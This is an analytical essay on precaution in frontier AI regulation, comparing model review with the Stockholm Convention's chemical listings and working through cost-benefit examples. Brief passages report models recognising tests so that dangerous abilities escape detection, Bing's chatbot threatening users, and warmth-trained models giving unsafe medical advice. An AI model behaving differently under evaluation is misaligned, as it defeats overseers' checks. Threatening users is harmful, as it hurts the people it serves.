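People using the model also have to specify a restriction. They can't use it to decide whether precaution applies to AI in general, because the losses from a false alarm depend on the restriction. A two-month delay, a limit on who may use an AI model and a permanent ban each need their own calculation. The regulator also has to include any new dangers the restriction would create. For example, some of the chemicals that replaced CFCs, which were destroying the ozone layer, proved toxic in animal tests.

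Kaivanto takes the unusual view that the precautionary principle is a "patch" for a mismatch between scientific reporting and policymaking. Scientists in many fields report a danger only when the evidence passes a fixed statistical threshold, whatever the consequences of being wrong, but policymakers need to take those consequences into account. On this view, nobody would need the principle if scientists reported probabilities and governments weighed them against the stakes.

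However, the principles are compatible only in versions that amount to counting both kinds of error, and many supporters of each principle want more than that. Kaivanto accepts that opposing groups would dispute nearly every number in the calculation. General-purpose models are the hardest case, because their uses are so open-ended that no one can credibly list the costs. For that reason, Kaivanto thinks such models are poorly suited to regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products on a small scale under a regulator's supervision. Kaivanto's model is therefore useful for identifying what a cautious regulator of frontier AI would need to know, but it can't provide that information.

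### A worked example

An example with invented numbers can show what people disagree about. Suppose a developer could release a model now or delay it for testing. The delay loses 10 units of benefit, where the units could be millions of dollars. If the model is harmful, releasing it causes a net loss of 1,000 units. The test catches 80% of harmful models, and the developer doesn't release a model that fails.

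If the chance that the model is harmful is *p*, testing prevents an expected loss of 0.8 × 1,000 × *p*, or 800*p*. If we ignore false alarms, testing is worth the delay, a loss of 10, when *p* is greater than 10 ÷ 800, or 1.25%. A regulator who puts the chance of harm at only 2% should still want the test.

False alarms make testing less attractive. Suppose the test wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless models, and each false alarm costs *B*. The expected cost of testing is then 10 + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *B*, and testing is worthwhile when *p* is greater than (10 + *fB*) ÷ (800 + *fB*).

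| Consequence of a false alarm | Harmless models wrongly flagged | Cost of each mistake | Testing pays if the chance of harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | – | – | 1.25% |
| The developer tests again, then releases | 10% | 10 | 1.4% |
| The developer abandons a useful model | 10% | 100 | 2.5% |
| The same, with a less accurate test | 20% | 100 | 3.7% |
| The developer abandons a very valuable model | 10% | 500 | 7.1% |

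The second row shows why proportionate measures matter. False alarms hardly change the answer if a failed test leads to another test or to a release with extra safeguards, but they matter much more if a failed test ends the project.

Suppose one expert puts the chance of harm at 0.5% and another at 5%. If testing raises no false alarms, the first expects it to save 4 units, less than it costs, and the second expects it to save 40. Citing precaution can't settle their disagreement, because both accept that the harm would be serious and that nobody is certain, and neither is using uncertainty as an excuse. The first expert thinks testing isn't worth its cost, which Principle 15 allows.

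Better evidence might also settle the disagreement by bringing the two experts' estimates together. Reducing the loss from delay would work too. If that loss were 2 units instead of 10, testing would be worthwhile at any chance of harm above 0.25%, and both experts should support it.

A regulator who can't tell which expert is right, and gives them equal weight, should use the average of their estimates, 2.75%. That favours testing in the first three rows of the table but not in the last two. Disagreement can therefore be a reason for caution when the possible harm is large, because the higher estimate has more effect on the average. But the regulator can reach this conclusion by arithmetic alone, without a separate principle.

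The result is very sensitive to the size of the loss. If a harmful release would cause a loss of 1,000,000, testing is worthwhile even at a one in 80,000 chance of harm, ignoring false alarms. Druzin and colleagues reason in roughly this way from small chances of human extinction to a strong duty. The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on a probability that nobody can estimate well enough to reliably tell one in 80,000 from one in 8 million.

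### How often do cautious regulators get it wrong?

The existing studies don't measure how often regulators restrict something harmless, though history could in principle show this. The studies do help with related questions.

Hansen and Tickner examined 88 alleged false alarms and found that only four were real false alarms. They searched for phrases such as "over-regulation" and "health scares" and interviewed people from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks. Most of the 88 cases came from a few books and reports critical of health scares. An earlier volume's editors had also asked industry for examples of needless precaution and received no suitable ones.

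Calculating a rate from these figures would also require the total number of precautionary rules governments made. Some of the four also differ from a ban on a product. The response to the maize blight was to plant extra maize, and the response to swine flu was a vaccination campaign.

The swine flu case also shows that it can be reasonable to act on an alarm that turns out to be false. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a flu that resembled the 1918 strain, and one died. President Ford set aside $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when the programme ended, and the epidemic never came. The 1968 pandemic had cost $3.9 billion, so in money alone, a programme that fully prevented another one would have been worth it if the chance of a pandemic was at least about 3.5%.

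The officials' real mistake may have been to neglect one adviser's cheaper proposal to make the vaccine and store it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. The committee never properly debated this, apparently because its leading member thought distribution would take too long.

Wiener later joined a larger comparison of Europe and the United States, *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues, 2005). Earlier comparisons had relied on famous cases, which can mislead. The team collected 11,992 descriptions of risks from the research literature, reduced them to 2,878 distinct risks, and drew 100 at random. For each risk, they judged which side had the stricter rules in each year from 1970 to 2004, scoring the year +1 if Europe was stricter, −1 if the United States was, and 0 for a tie.

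The average difference in strictness across all 100 risks was close to zero. Europe became slightly stricter relative to the other side after about 1990, but its lead was still less than 0.1 points in 2004. The two sides were equally strict in every year for 33 of the risks, although for 12 of those the researchers found no rules on either side and recorded a tie by default.

The random sample is a great improvement, but Hammitt and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring has limits. It uses the rules as written, not as enforced, and gives every risk the same weight, so a big difference on a major danger counts no more than a small difference on a minor one. An essay in The Regulatory Review describes a significant shift around 1990 from stricter American rules to stricter European ones, citing areas such as pesticides, car emissions and new drugs. Both accounts could be right if the shift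 was mainly in rules on prominent risks.

Neither comparison shows whether the stricter side was correct. A stricter country may have prevented more harm, or it may have raised more false alarms. The false-alarm rate in the worked example therefore has no good historical estimate, and any estimate from chemicals or food might not hold for AI.

### How much evidence should AI policy wait for?

Governments could try to find out more before they act. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with advisers from more than 30 countries, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Acting early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The review makes no policy recommendations, including on whether to act early or wait.

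Evidence about AI's harms is slow to arrive, partly because tests before release often fail to predict how a model behaves in use. In one study, researchers trained language models to sound warmer, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, though their scores on standard tests hardly changed. Models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed. Developers keep much of what they know private, and competition discourages them from delaying a release to learn more.

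If the test in the worked example caught only 20% of harmful models instead of 80%, the delay would be worthwhile only when the chance of harm exceeded 5%, even if the test raised no false alarms. Poor tests weaken the case for delaying a model to run them, but they can strengthen the case for measures that don't depend on tests, such as limiting access.

Some politicians and researchers want stronger evidence before governments impose strict rules. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, and said that regulation must rest on empirical evidence. That year, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal" policies.

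It is reasonable to require a stronger case for expensive measures, as in the worked example. But a 5% chance of a large enough loss can justify strict measures, as in the earlier virus model example, even though no scientist would call a harm with those odds well established.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that waiting for evidence can prevent anyone from collecting it. They distinguish rules about what developers may do, such as a ban on releasing a model, from rules about how developers work, such as a duty to register a model or report incidents. A lack of evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to adopt reporting rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

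Companies have little reason to produce evidence of AI's harms voluntarily. Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users in 2023, and the company never published a report on why. Lawyers also advise businesses not to write down dangers that an opponent could later use in court. Casper and colleagues propose 15 measures to produce more of this evidence, including independent risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and letting courts compare a developer's safety records with those of its competitors. In February 2025, they judged that the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 and the United States only one, which was to set up a government AI institute. California has since adopted some of the others through its disclosure law.

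They also warn that industries have used demands for more evidence to delay regulation, and quote a doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". The comparison is a reason to ask who is demanding more evidence, but it doesn't show that the demand is wrong. The evidence against tobacco was already strong in 1965, while the evidence about extinction from AI is thin. They also complain that the 2024 article by Bommasani's group omitted five authors' ties to companies. The article should have disclosed those ties, but its argument still has to be judged on its merits.

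The two groups agree more than this exchange suggests. Even the 2024 article called for incident reporting and a register of models, though Casper and colleagues object that it gave regulators no particular role in them. A later version, *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science* in 2025, argued that policy should speed up the production of evidence as well as follow it. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much governments should make compulsory now.

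Casper and colleagues have the better argument on that question when a rule costs little. If a reporting duty cost 1 unit in the worked example and prevented as much harm as the test, it would be worthwhile at a chance of harm of about 0.1%. Reporting alone would surely prevent less, but it could still be worthwhile if it prevented much less. Their distinction is less helpful for compulsory testing that delays a release for months, because such testing is formally a rule about how developers work but can cost as much as a temporary ban.

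Someone also has to judge when there is enough evidence. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes a leading role for one of the field's largest research conferences. The conference's members have the expertise, but Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers there in 2023, according to Casper and colleagues. A conference could report what researchers agree on and how confident they are, but it would be a poor choice for deciding how much risk the public should accept.

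More evidence will not remove the need for that decision, because some tests will remain inconclusive. Bommasani's group proposed a blueprint that would set out possible policy responses to different conditions. Casper and colleagues rightly find the proposal too vague, but a specific version would be useful. If a government announced before a test what it would do after a clear pass, a clear failure or an ambiguous result, neither the developer nor its critics could change the standard of proof once they had seen the score.

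## Could a chemical-style review work for AI whose risks change with use?

A review like the Stockholm Convention's could identify which AI models need scrutiny, but its decision on each model would come too late and soon be out of date. Temporary permission, with new tests at each renewal, would suit AI better. That works only while the developer controls the model, so publishing a model's weights needs more evidence than selling access to it.

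### What changes after release

A chemical's persistence depends mostly on its structure. Half-lives vary with temperature and oxygen, but chemists who repeat a measurement ten years later under the same conditions should get about the same result. The Review Committee can therefore establish once that a chemical is persistent and rely on that finding.

An AI system's abilities depend on the model, the tools people connect to it, any later training (fine-tuning) and how long users let it work. The harm it does also depends on who uses it and how good the defences are. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) notes that a system may get new tools or responsibilities after its first evaluation, which leaves the earlier findings incomplete.

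Testers now have good measurements of how working time affects what a model can do. Models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and testers usually stop a model after a fixed number of them. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports the effect of raising that limit on hacking tasks. With 2.5 million tokens per task, one recent model had an 80% chance of finishing a task that takes a skilled person about 40 minutes. With 50 million tokens, the same model could do tasks that take a skilled person about four hours. In an earlier study of simulated attacks on computer networks, AISI found that going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and the person running the model needed no particular technical skill.

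Nobody had altered the models in these tests. As tokens get cheaper, an attack that few people can afford when a model comes out may be affordable for many people a year later.

More working time helps in some areas but not others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks and found large gains in hacking, advanced mathematics and some other areas. On a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within the usual limit. The gains seem largest where a model can check its own work, for example by running code.

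Risk can also fall after release. If software companies use a model to find and fix flaws in their products, an attacker who gets the same model later will find fewer.

A chemical's risk also depends on how it is used, and the Convention allows for this. The listing of PFOA also covers a related chemical, PFOI, which companies use to make an ingredient for producing inhalers. An industry federation told the Review Committee in 2025 that this use releases less than six grams of PFOI into the environment, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. PFOA in fire-fighting foam goes straight onto the ground. The Conference exempted the inhaler use until 2036 at the latest, subject to periodic review. Under Article 3(6), a Party with an exemption must also ensure that its users prevent or minimise human exposure and releases.

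The Convention combines a lasting judgement about the substance with temporary permission for particular uses. For AI, regulators would have to revisit their judgement about the model as well as the permissions for its uses.

### Screening a frontier model

Suppose governments adopted an AI convention with the same three stages of review as the Stockholm Convention, and one of them proposed a new frontier model for review. The developer trained it with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. In standard tests, it finishes hacking tasks that take an expert two hours, and it can work for a day without supervision. The developer wants to sell access now and publish the weights in six months.

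Four measures could replace the screening criteria in Annex D:

| Measure | What works | What breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer knows it before release, and it is one number | It misses gains from tools, longer working time and more efficient training |
| Tested capabilities | They are the most direct evidence of possible harm | Scores depend on the time, tools and attempts that testers allow |
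| Autonomy | It indicates how much one person could do with many copies | It grows when users add better software or more working time |
| Ease of copying | Anyone can check whether the weights are public | The answer can change overnight through publication or theft |

Training compute is the measure most like Annex D's numerical criteria, but it is becoming less useful. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that rules based on training compute are becoming incomplete because capability increasingly comes from how people run a model. It cites research by Pistillo and Villalobos, who identified four ways for a developer to get around a training threshold, including spending more compute on running the model.

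*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, gives a reason to keep the thresholds. Extra running time brings diminishing returns, and training compute still limits what a model can do in total. Training compute is therefore a reasonable way to choose models for review, but reviewers should not clear a model that testers have found dangerous just because it used little training compute.

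It would be a mistake to copy Annex D's rule that a chemical must meet all four criteria. A dangerous model would fail the last measure and escape review if its developer kept the weights private. A better rule would require evidence of a dangerous capability and use the other measures to decide how urgent the review is. A high compute figure could also trigger compulsory testing, which would fill a gap in the Stockholm procedure, where a chemical that nobody has tested for toxicity will probably not meet the screening criteria.

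Screening could work for AI because reviewers need only a reason to look further. The proposed model's hacking results would easily give them one.

### Writing the risk profile

The Committee asks whether a chemical's long-range transport is likely to cause significant harm that warrants global action. Reviewers of the proposed model would ask whether its foreseeable uses, including those in other countries, are likely to cause such harm.

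Much of Annex E would carry over to AI. It calls for information on uses, releases, exposure and the combined effects of several chemicals, according to the text from the Centre for International Law. An AI profile would describe who can get access, which tools they could add and how well the safeguards work. Annex E also covers what a chemical turns into in the environment, which is like asking what a model can do after fine-tuning.

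The first difficulty is that a model's hacking score depends on how many tokens it is allowed to use. AISI estimates that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the length of hacking tasks the best current models can do from about two hours to about 14. Both figures could be correct for the proposed model, so its profile should include both. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting results across a wide range of budgets. Results at the high end indicate what a well-funded group could do, and those at the low end show how accessible misuse would be to people with little money.

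Reviewers would also have to test the software around the model. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) proposes keeping a model fixed while changing that software, for example by making the model present a plan and wait for confirmation. Some developers already try to account for what users might add. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of their policies, quotes one company that prepares its test version with the tools an attacker might use. The assessors approved of parts of this approach but wanted more detail on how the company accounts for later enhancements.

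This testing is expensive, and EU law limits how much of it a regulator may demand. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) explains that the law requires evaluations to provide useful information about risk without burdening developers excessively. One sensible limit would be to stop raising the budget when doing so no longer helps the model solve harder tasks. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" in roughly this way.

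Some models recognise tests, which makes the results weaker evidence of how they will behave in use.

Under Article 9(5) of the Convention, Parties that exchange information may not treat information on human health and safety as confidential. AI developers keep many of their test results private, so a similar rule would help considerably by letting outsiders check a company's conclusions. It would need an exception for details that could help someone build a weapon.

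Reviewers with good access to a model could write a useful profile of it, but the profile would describe the model only under the conditions they tested. The Committee can revise a chemical's profile when new studies appear, as it agreed to do for Dechlorane Plus, but an AI model's profile would have to be revised routinely.

### Weighing costs and alternatives

Parts of the third stage, which compares possible controls, would suit AI well. Reviewers could ask whether a less dangerous model does the same job, just as the Committee asks whether flame retardants have safer alternatives. They could also compare intermediate controls, such as selling the proposed model with its full hacking ability only to vetted security companies and giving everyone else a restricted version.

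Listing an AI model's uses would be much harder. The Committee already struggles to do this for chemicals, and companies revealed some uses of UV-328 only after the ban. A general-purpose model has far more uses, many of which customers will invent after the review. Reviewers could more reliably estimate the losses from restricting one capability, such as writing working attacks on software, than the losses from withholding the whole model.

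Reviewers would also have to consider other developers. If three competitors sell equally capable models, restricting only the model under review would have most of the drawbacks of a restriction and little of the benefit. A convention would have to restrict the capability in every model that had it, so reviewers would need to compare models from rival companies and countries.

### Reviews that take years

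UV-328's listing, the quickest of the recent ones described earlier, took about two and a half years. OpenAI released at least six models between August 2025 and March 2026, counting only those that McFadyen and colleagues list. At that pace, it would release more than 20 during a review as long as UV-328's.

AI capabilities also change during a review. AISI had estimated that the length of hacking tasks the best models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. If that continued for two and a half years, the best models could complete tasks about 80 times as long. AISI now thinks its fixed token limit made progress look slower than it was.

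The Convention has no provisional measure that restricts a chemical while the Committee studies it. An AI convention would need one, because a model would probably be obsolete by the time its review ended. The measure should have a short time limit, because a regulator that could extend it indefinitely would have little reason to finish the review.

Article 3(3), the rule on new chemicals, is a better starting point than the listing procedure because it does not depend on an international vote. Under a similar rule for AI, national authorities could assess each model within weeks, using common tests and danger levels that governments set and update through the slower international process.

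### Which versions count as the same model?

Chemical regulators have partly solved the problem of variants. The Conference can list a chemical together with its salts and related compounds, so a manufacturer cannot escape a ban by slightly changing the molecule.

Applying a broad listing takes a lot of work. When aircraft manufacturers asked suppliers about medium-chain chlorinated paraffins, they identified 82 separate registry numbers. The Committee maintains "indicative lists" of substances these listings cover. In 2025, China's member worried that overlaps between the lists could confuse countries and lead them to break the rules accidentally. The chair, Peter Dawson, answered that the legal duty comes from the definition in the listing and that the lists are only a guide.

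AI models vary more easily than chemicals. A user can fine-tune the proposed model, compress it to run on cheaper chips or merge it with another model. A competitor without access to the weights can still train a new model on the original's answers, a method called distillation. A review of one version can also miss what the developer's newer version can do. McFadyen and colleagues report that Anthropic gave AISI two versions of Claude Mythos Preview to test, and that the newer one was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish.

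A convention could define derivatives by descent, covering every model built from the original weights. This definition is fairly clear, but it would cover a small, harmless version and exclude a separately trained model as dangerous as the original. Defining derivatives by capability would avoid both errors, but authorities would have to test every version.

The best compromise is probably to presume that a model built from restricted weights falls under the restriction until its developer shows that it lacks the dangerous capability. Other models would go through screening as usual. This would put the burden of proof on whoever modified the model, which is fair because that person knows what changed. Distilled models would remain a problem, since it can be hard to prove which model's answers a company trained on.

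### Inferring danger from similar models

Nobody can fully test every version of an AI model, so reviewers would have to rely on read-across, which means inferring a model's risks from evidence about similar models. Members of the Review Committee disagree about read-across even for chemicals. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that when the Committee discussed Dechlorane Plus in 2021, an American observer said the Committee should judge chemicals on the available evidence and not by comparing them with other substances. A British observer wanted a clear justification for any use of the method.

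Brominated dioxins act on the same receptor as chlorinated ones, which was a good reason to infer the risks of one group from the other. AI researchers seldom have a comparable reason to infer one model's risks from another's. Two models may have similar training compute and average scores but differ in whether they can carry out a particular attack, and usually nobody can explain why.

Comparing a model with its predecessor is more promising but still unreliable. AISI found that newer models do worse than older ones on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite. Newer models also tend to gain more from extra working time, so an assessment based on the previous model could underestimate the new one.

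The authorities could reasonably use read-across to start a review, but not to clear a model. If the previous version could break into company networks, they should assume that the new one can too until tests show otherwise. A harmless previous version is only weak evidence that its successor is harmless. A lightly compressed copy is an exception, because it shares nearly everything with the original.

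### Releases that nobody can undo

Once the developer publishes the proposed model's weights, nobody can recall them. A chemical ban also cannot recover what has already leaked into rivers, but it can stop new production. The Convention also requires Parties to manage stockpiles and waste, and the remaining stock shrinks as they destroy it. Weights are easy to copy and the files do not wear out, so a ban on further publication would leave existing copies in use.

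Open-weight release also removes most ways of responding to later changes. If a developer finds a new danger in a hosted model (one that runs on the company's own servers), it can add a filter, suspend accounts or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, users can remove the safeguards and keep the old version. They also benefit as tools improve and the model becomes cheaper to run. The risk profile for releasing the weights would therefore have to cover what people might do with the model years later, without safeguards.

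There are good reasons to publish weights anyway. Outside researchers can study the model directly, and a hospital can run it without sending patient records to another company. The added danger is smaller if an equally capable open model already exists, or if the model needs so many chips that few people can run it. A ban on hosting known copies could still reduce casual misuse, though it would not stop a determined group.

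The case for precaution is stronger for publication than for hosted access, because a developer that waits can still choose whether to publish. Suppose that waiting six months would lose 5 units of benefit, that publication has a 2% chance of causing a loss of 1,000 units, and that six months of hosted use would reveal half of such dangers in time. Waiting would then prevent an expected loss of 10 units, twice the lost benefit. If hosted use would reveal only a tenth of the dangers, waiting would prevent an expected loss of only 2 units, and the developer would need a better reason to wait.

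### Staged release and permission that expires

Staged release means giving a model to more people, or giving users more of its abilities, as evidence accumulates. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. It published a small version in February and the full one in November, after watching for misuse. More recently, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview first to companies that would fix software.

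For the proposed model, the stages could be vetted security companies, then paying customers with safeguards, and finally publication. The regulator should decide in advance what results would allow or prevent each step. If it waits, the developer will already have announced a date and signed up customers, and stopping will be harder. One weakness is that vetted users behave well, so the first stage provides little evidence about how criminals would use the model. The approach also gives the selected companies an advantage over their competitors.

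A licence that expires would deal more directly with changing risk. The Stockholm Convention's five-year exemptions already work this way, and a Party that wants an extension has to report why it still needs the exemption. Some exemptions last much longer. The Convention allows UV-328 in certain replacement parts until the product wears out or until 2044, whichever comes first.

Five years is far too long for a frontier model. A licence might last six months and end early after a specified event:

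- The developer gives the model a powerful new tool.
- The cost of running it falls to a tenth.
- Someone finds a reliable way around its safeguards.
- Thieves copy the weights.

The developer would have to supply new tests at renewal, so an inconclusive result would count against the company. Renewal could still become a formality. Governments have extended chemical exemptions when an industry said it was not ready, and withdrawing a model that thousands of businesses relied on would be even harder. Requiring the developer to keep an older, safer version available would make a threat to refuse renewal more credible.

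Monitoring after release has worked well for chemicals because they leave traces that outsiders can measure. Researchers found UV-328 in seabird eggs without seeking a manufacturer's permission. AI misuse, however, may leave no public trace. The developer of a hosted model can look for suspicious requests, but this means reading or scanning customers' conversations. Regulators mostly depend on what the company tells them. Once people run the weights on their own computers, even the developer cannot see how they use the model.

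Incident reports would fill some of these gaps. They are most useful for frequent harms, since a regulator can notice that a tool keeps causing harm and shorten its licence. A low count is weak evidence of safety, because victims may not know that an attacker used AI. Reports also cannot give early warning of a catastrophe that happens without smaller incidents first, so they can supplement pre-release tests but not replace them.

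### Proposed international agreements

Some proposals for AI treaties include a body that could stop a developer. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 and proposes a treaty that would require strict oversight of AI development above a compute threshold. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The network would have more power than the Review Committee, which can only make recommendations. The power to pause would constrain developers whether or not the treaty mentioned precaution.

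In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set up a 40-member scientific panel to assess research on AI's risks and benefits. The panel's reports are supposed to inform policy without prescribing it, so unlike the Stockholm Convention's review committee, it cannot recommend a ban.

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most restrictive detailed proposal. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Article I of the draft bars countries from developing AI that may lead to superintelligence, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). A related text from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, presents its articles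 as an illustration that governments would probably divide among several treaties.

Scher and colleagues give a precautionary argument for these limits, though they do not call it that. They argue that the limit on training should be conservative because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous. An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections. If the two governments agreed, they could change a threshold much faster than the Stockholm Convention's 186 Parties could.

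The proposed model in the example is 300 times over the MIRI limit, so its developer could not lawfully have trained it and there would be no risk profile to write. The limit avoids most of the problems with reviewing models one at a time, but it would also have prohibited gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up beneficial AI, impose costs on industry and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. They think a 10% chance of human extinction justifies this. A government that considers the chance much smaller would probably prefer licences and staged release.

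Even this agreement would not fully solve the problem of changing risk, because people could keep using existing models and give them better tools and more time to work. Scher and colleagues also expect better algorithms to make models trained at the limit more capable each year. They would therefore restrict some AI research and require any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to operate in a monitored facility. They acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.
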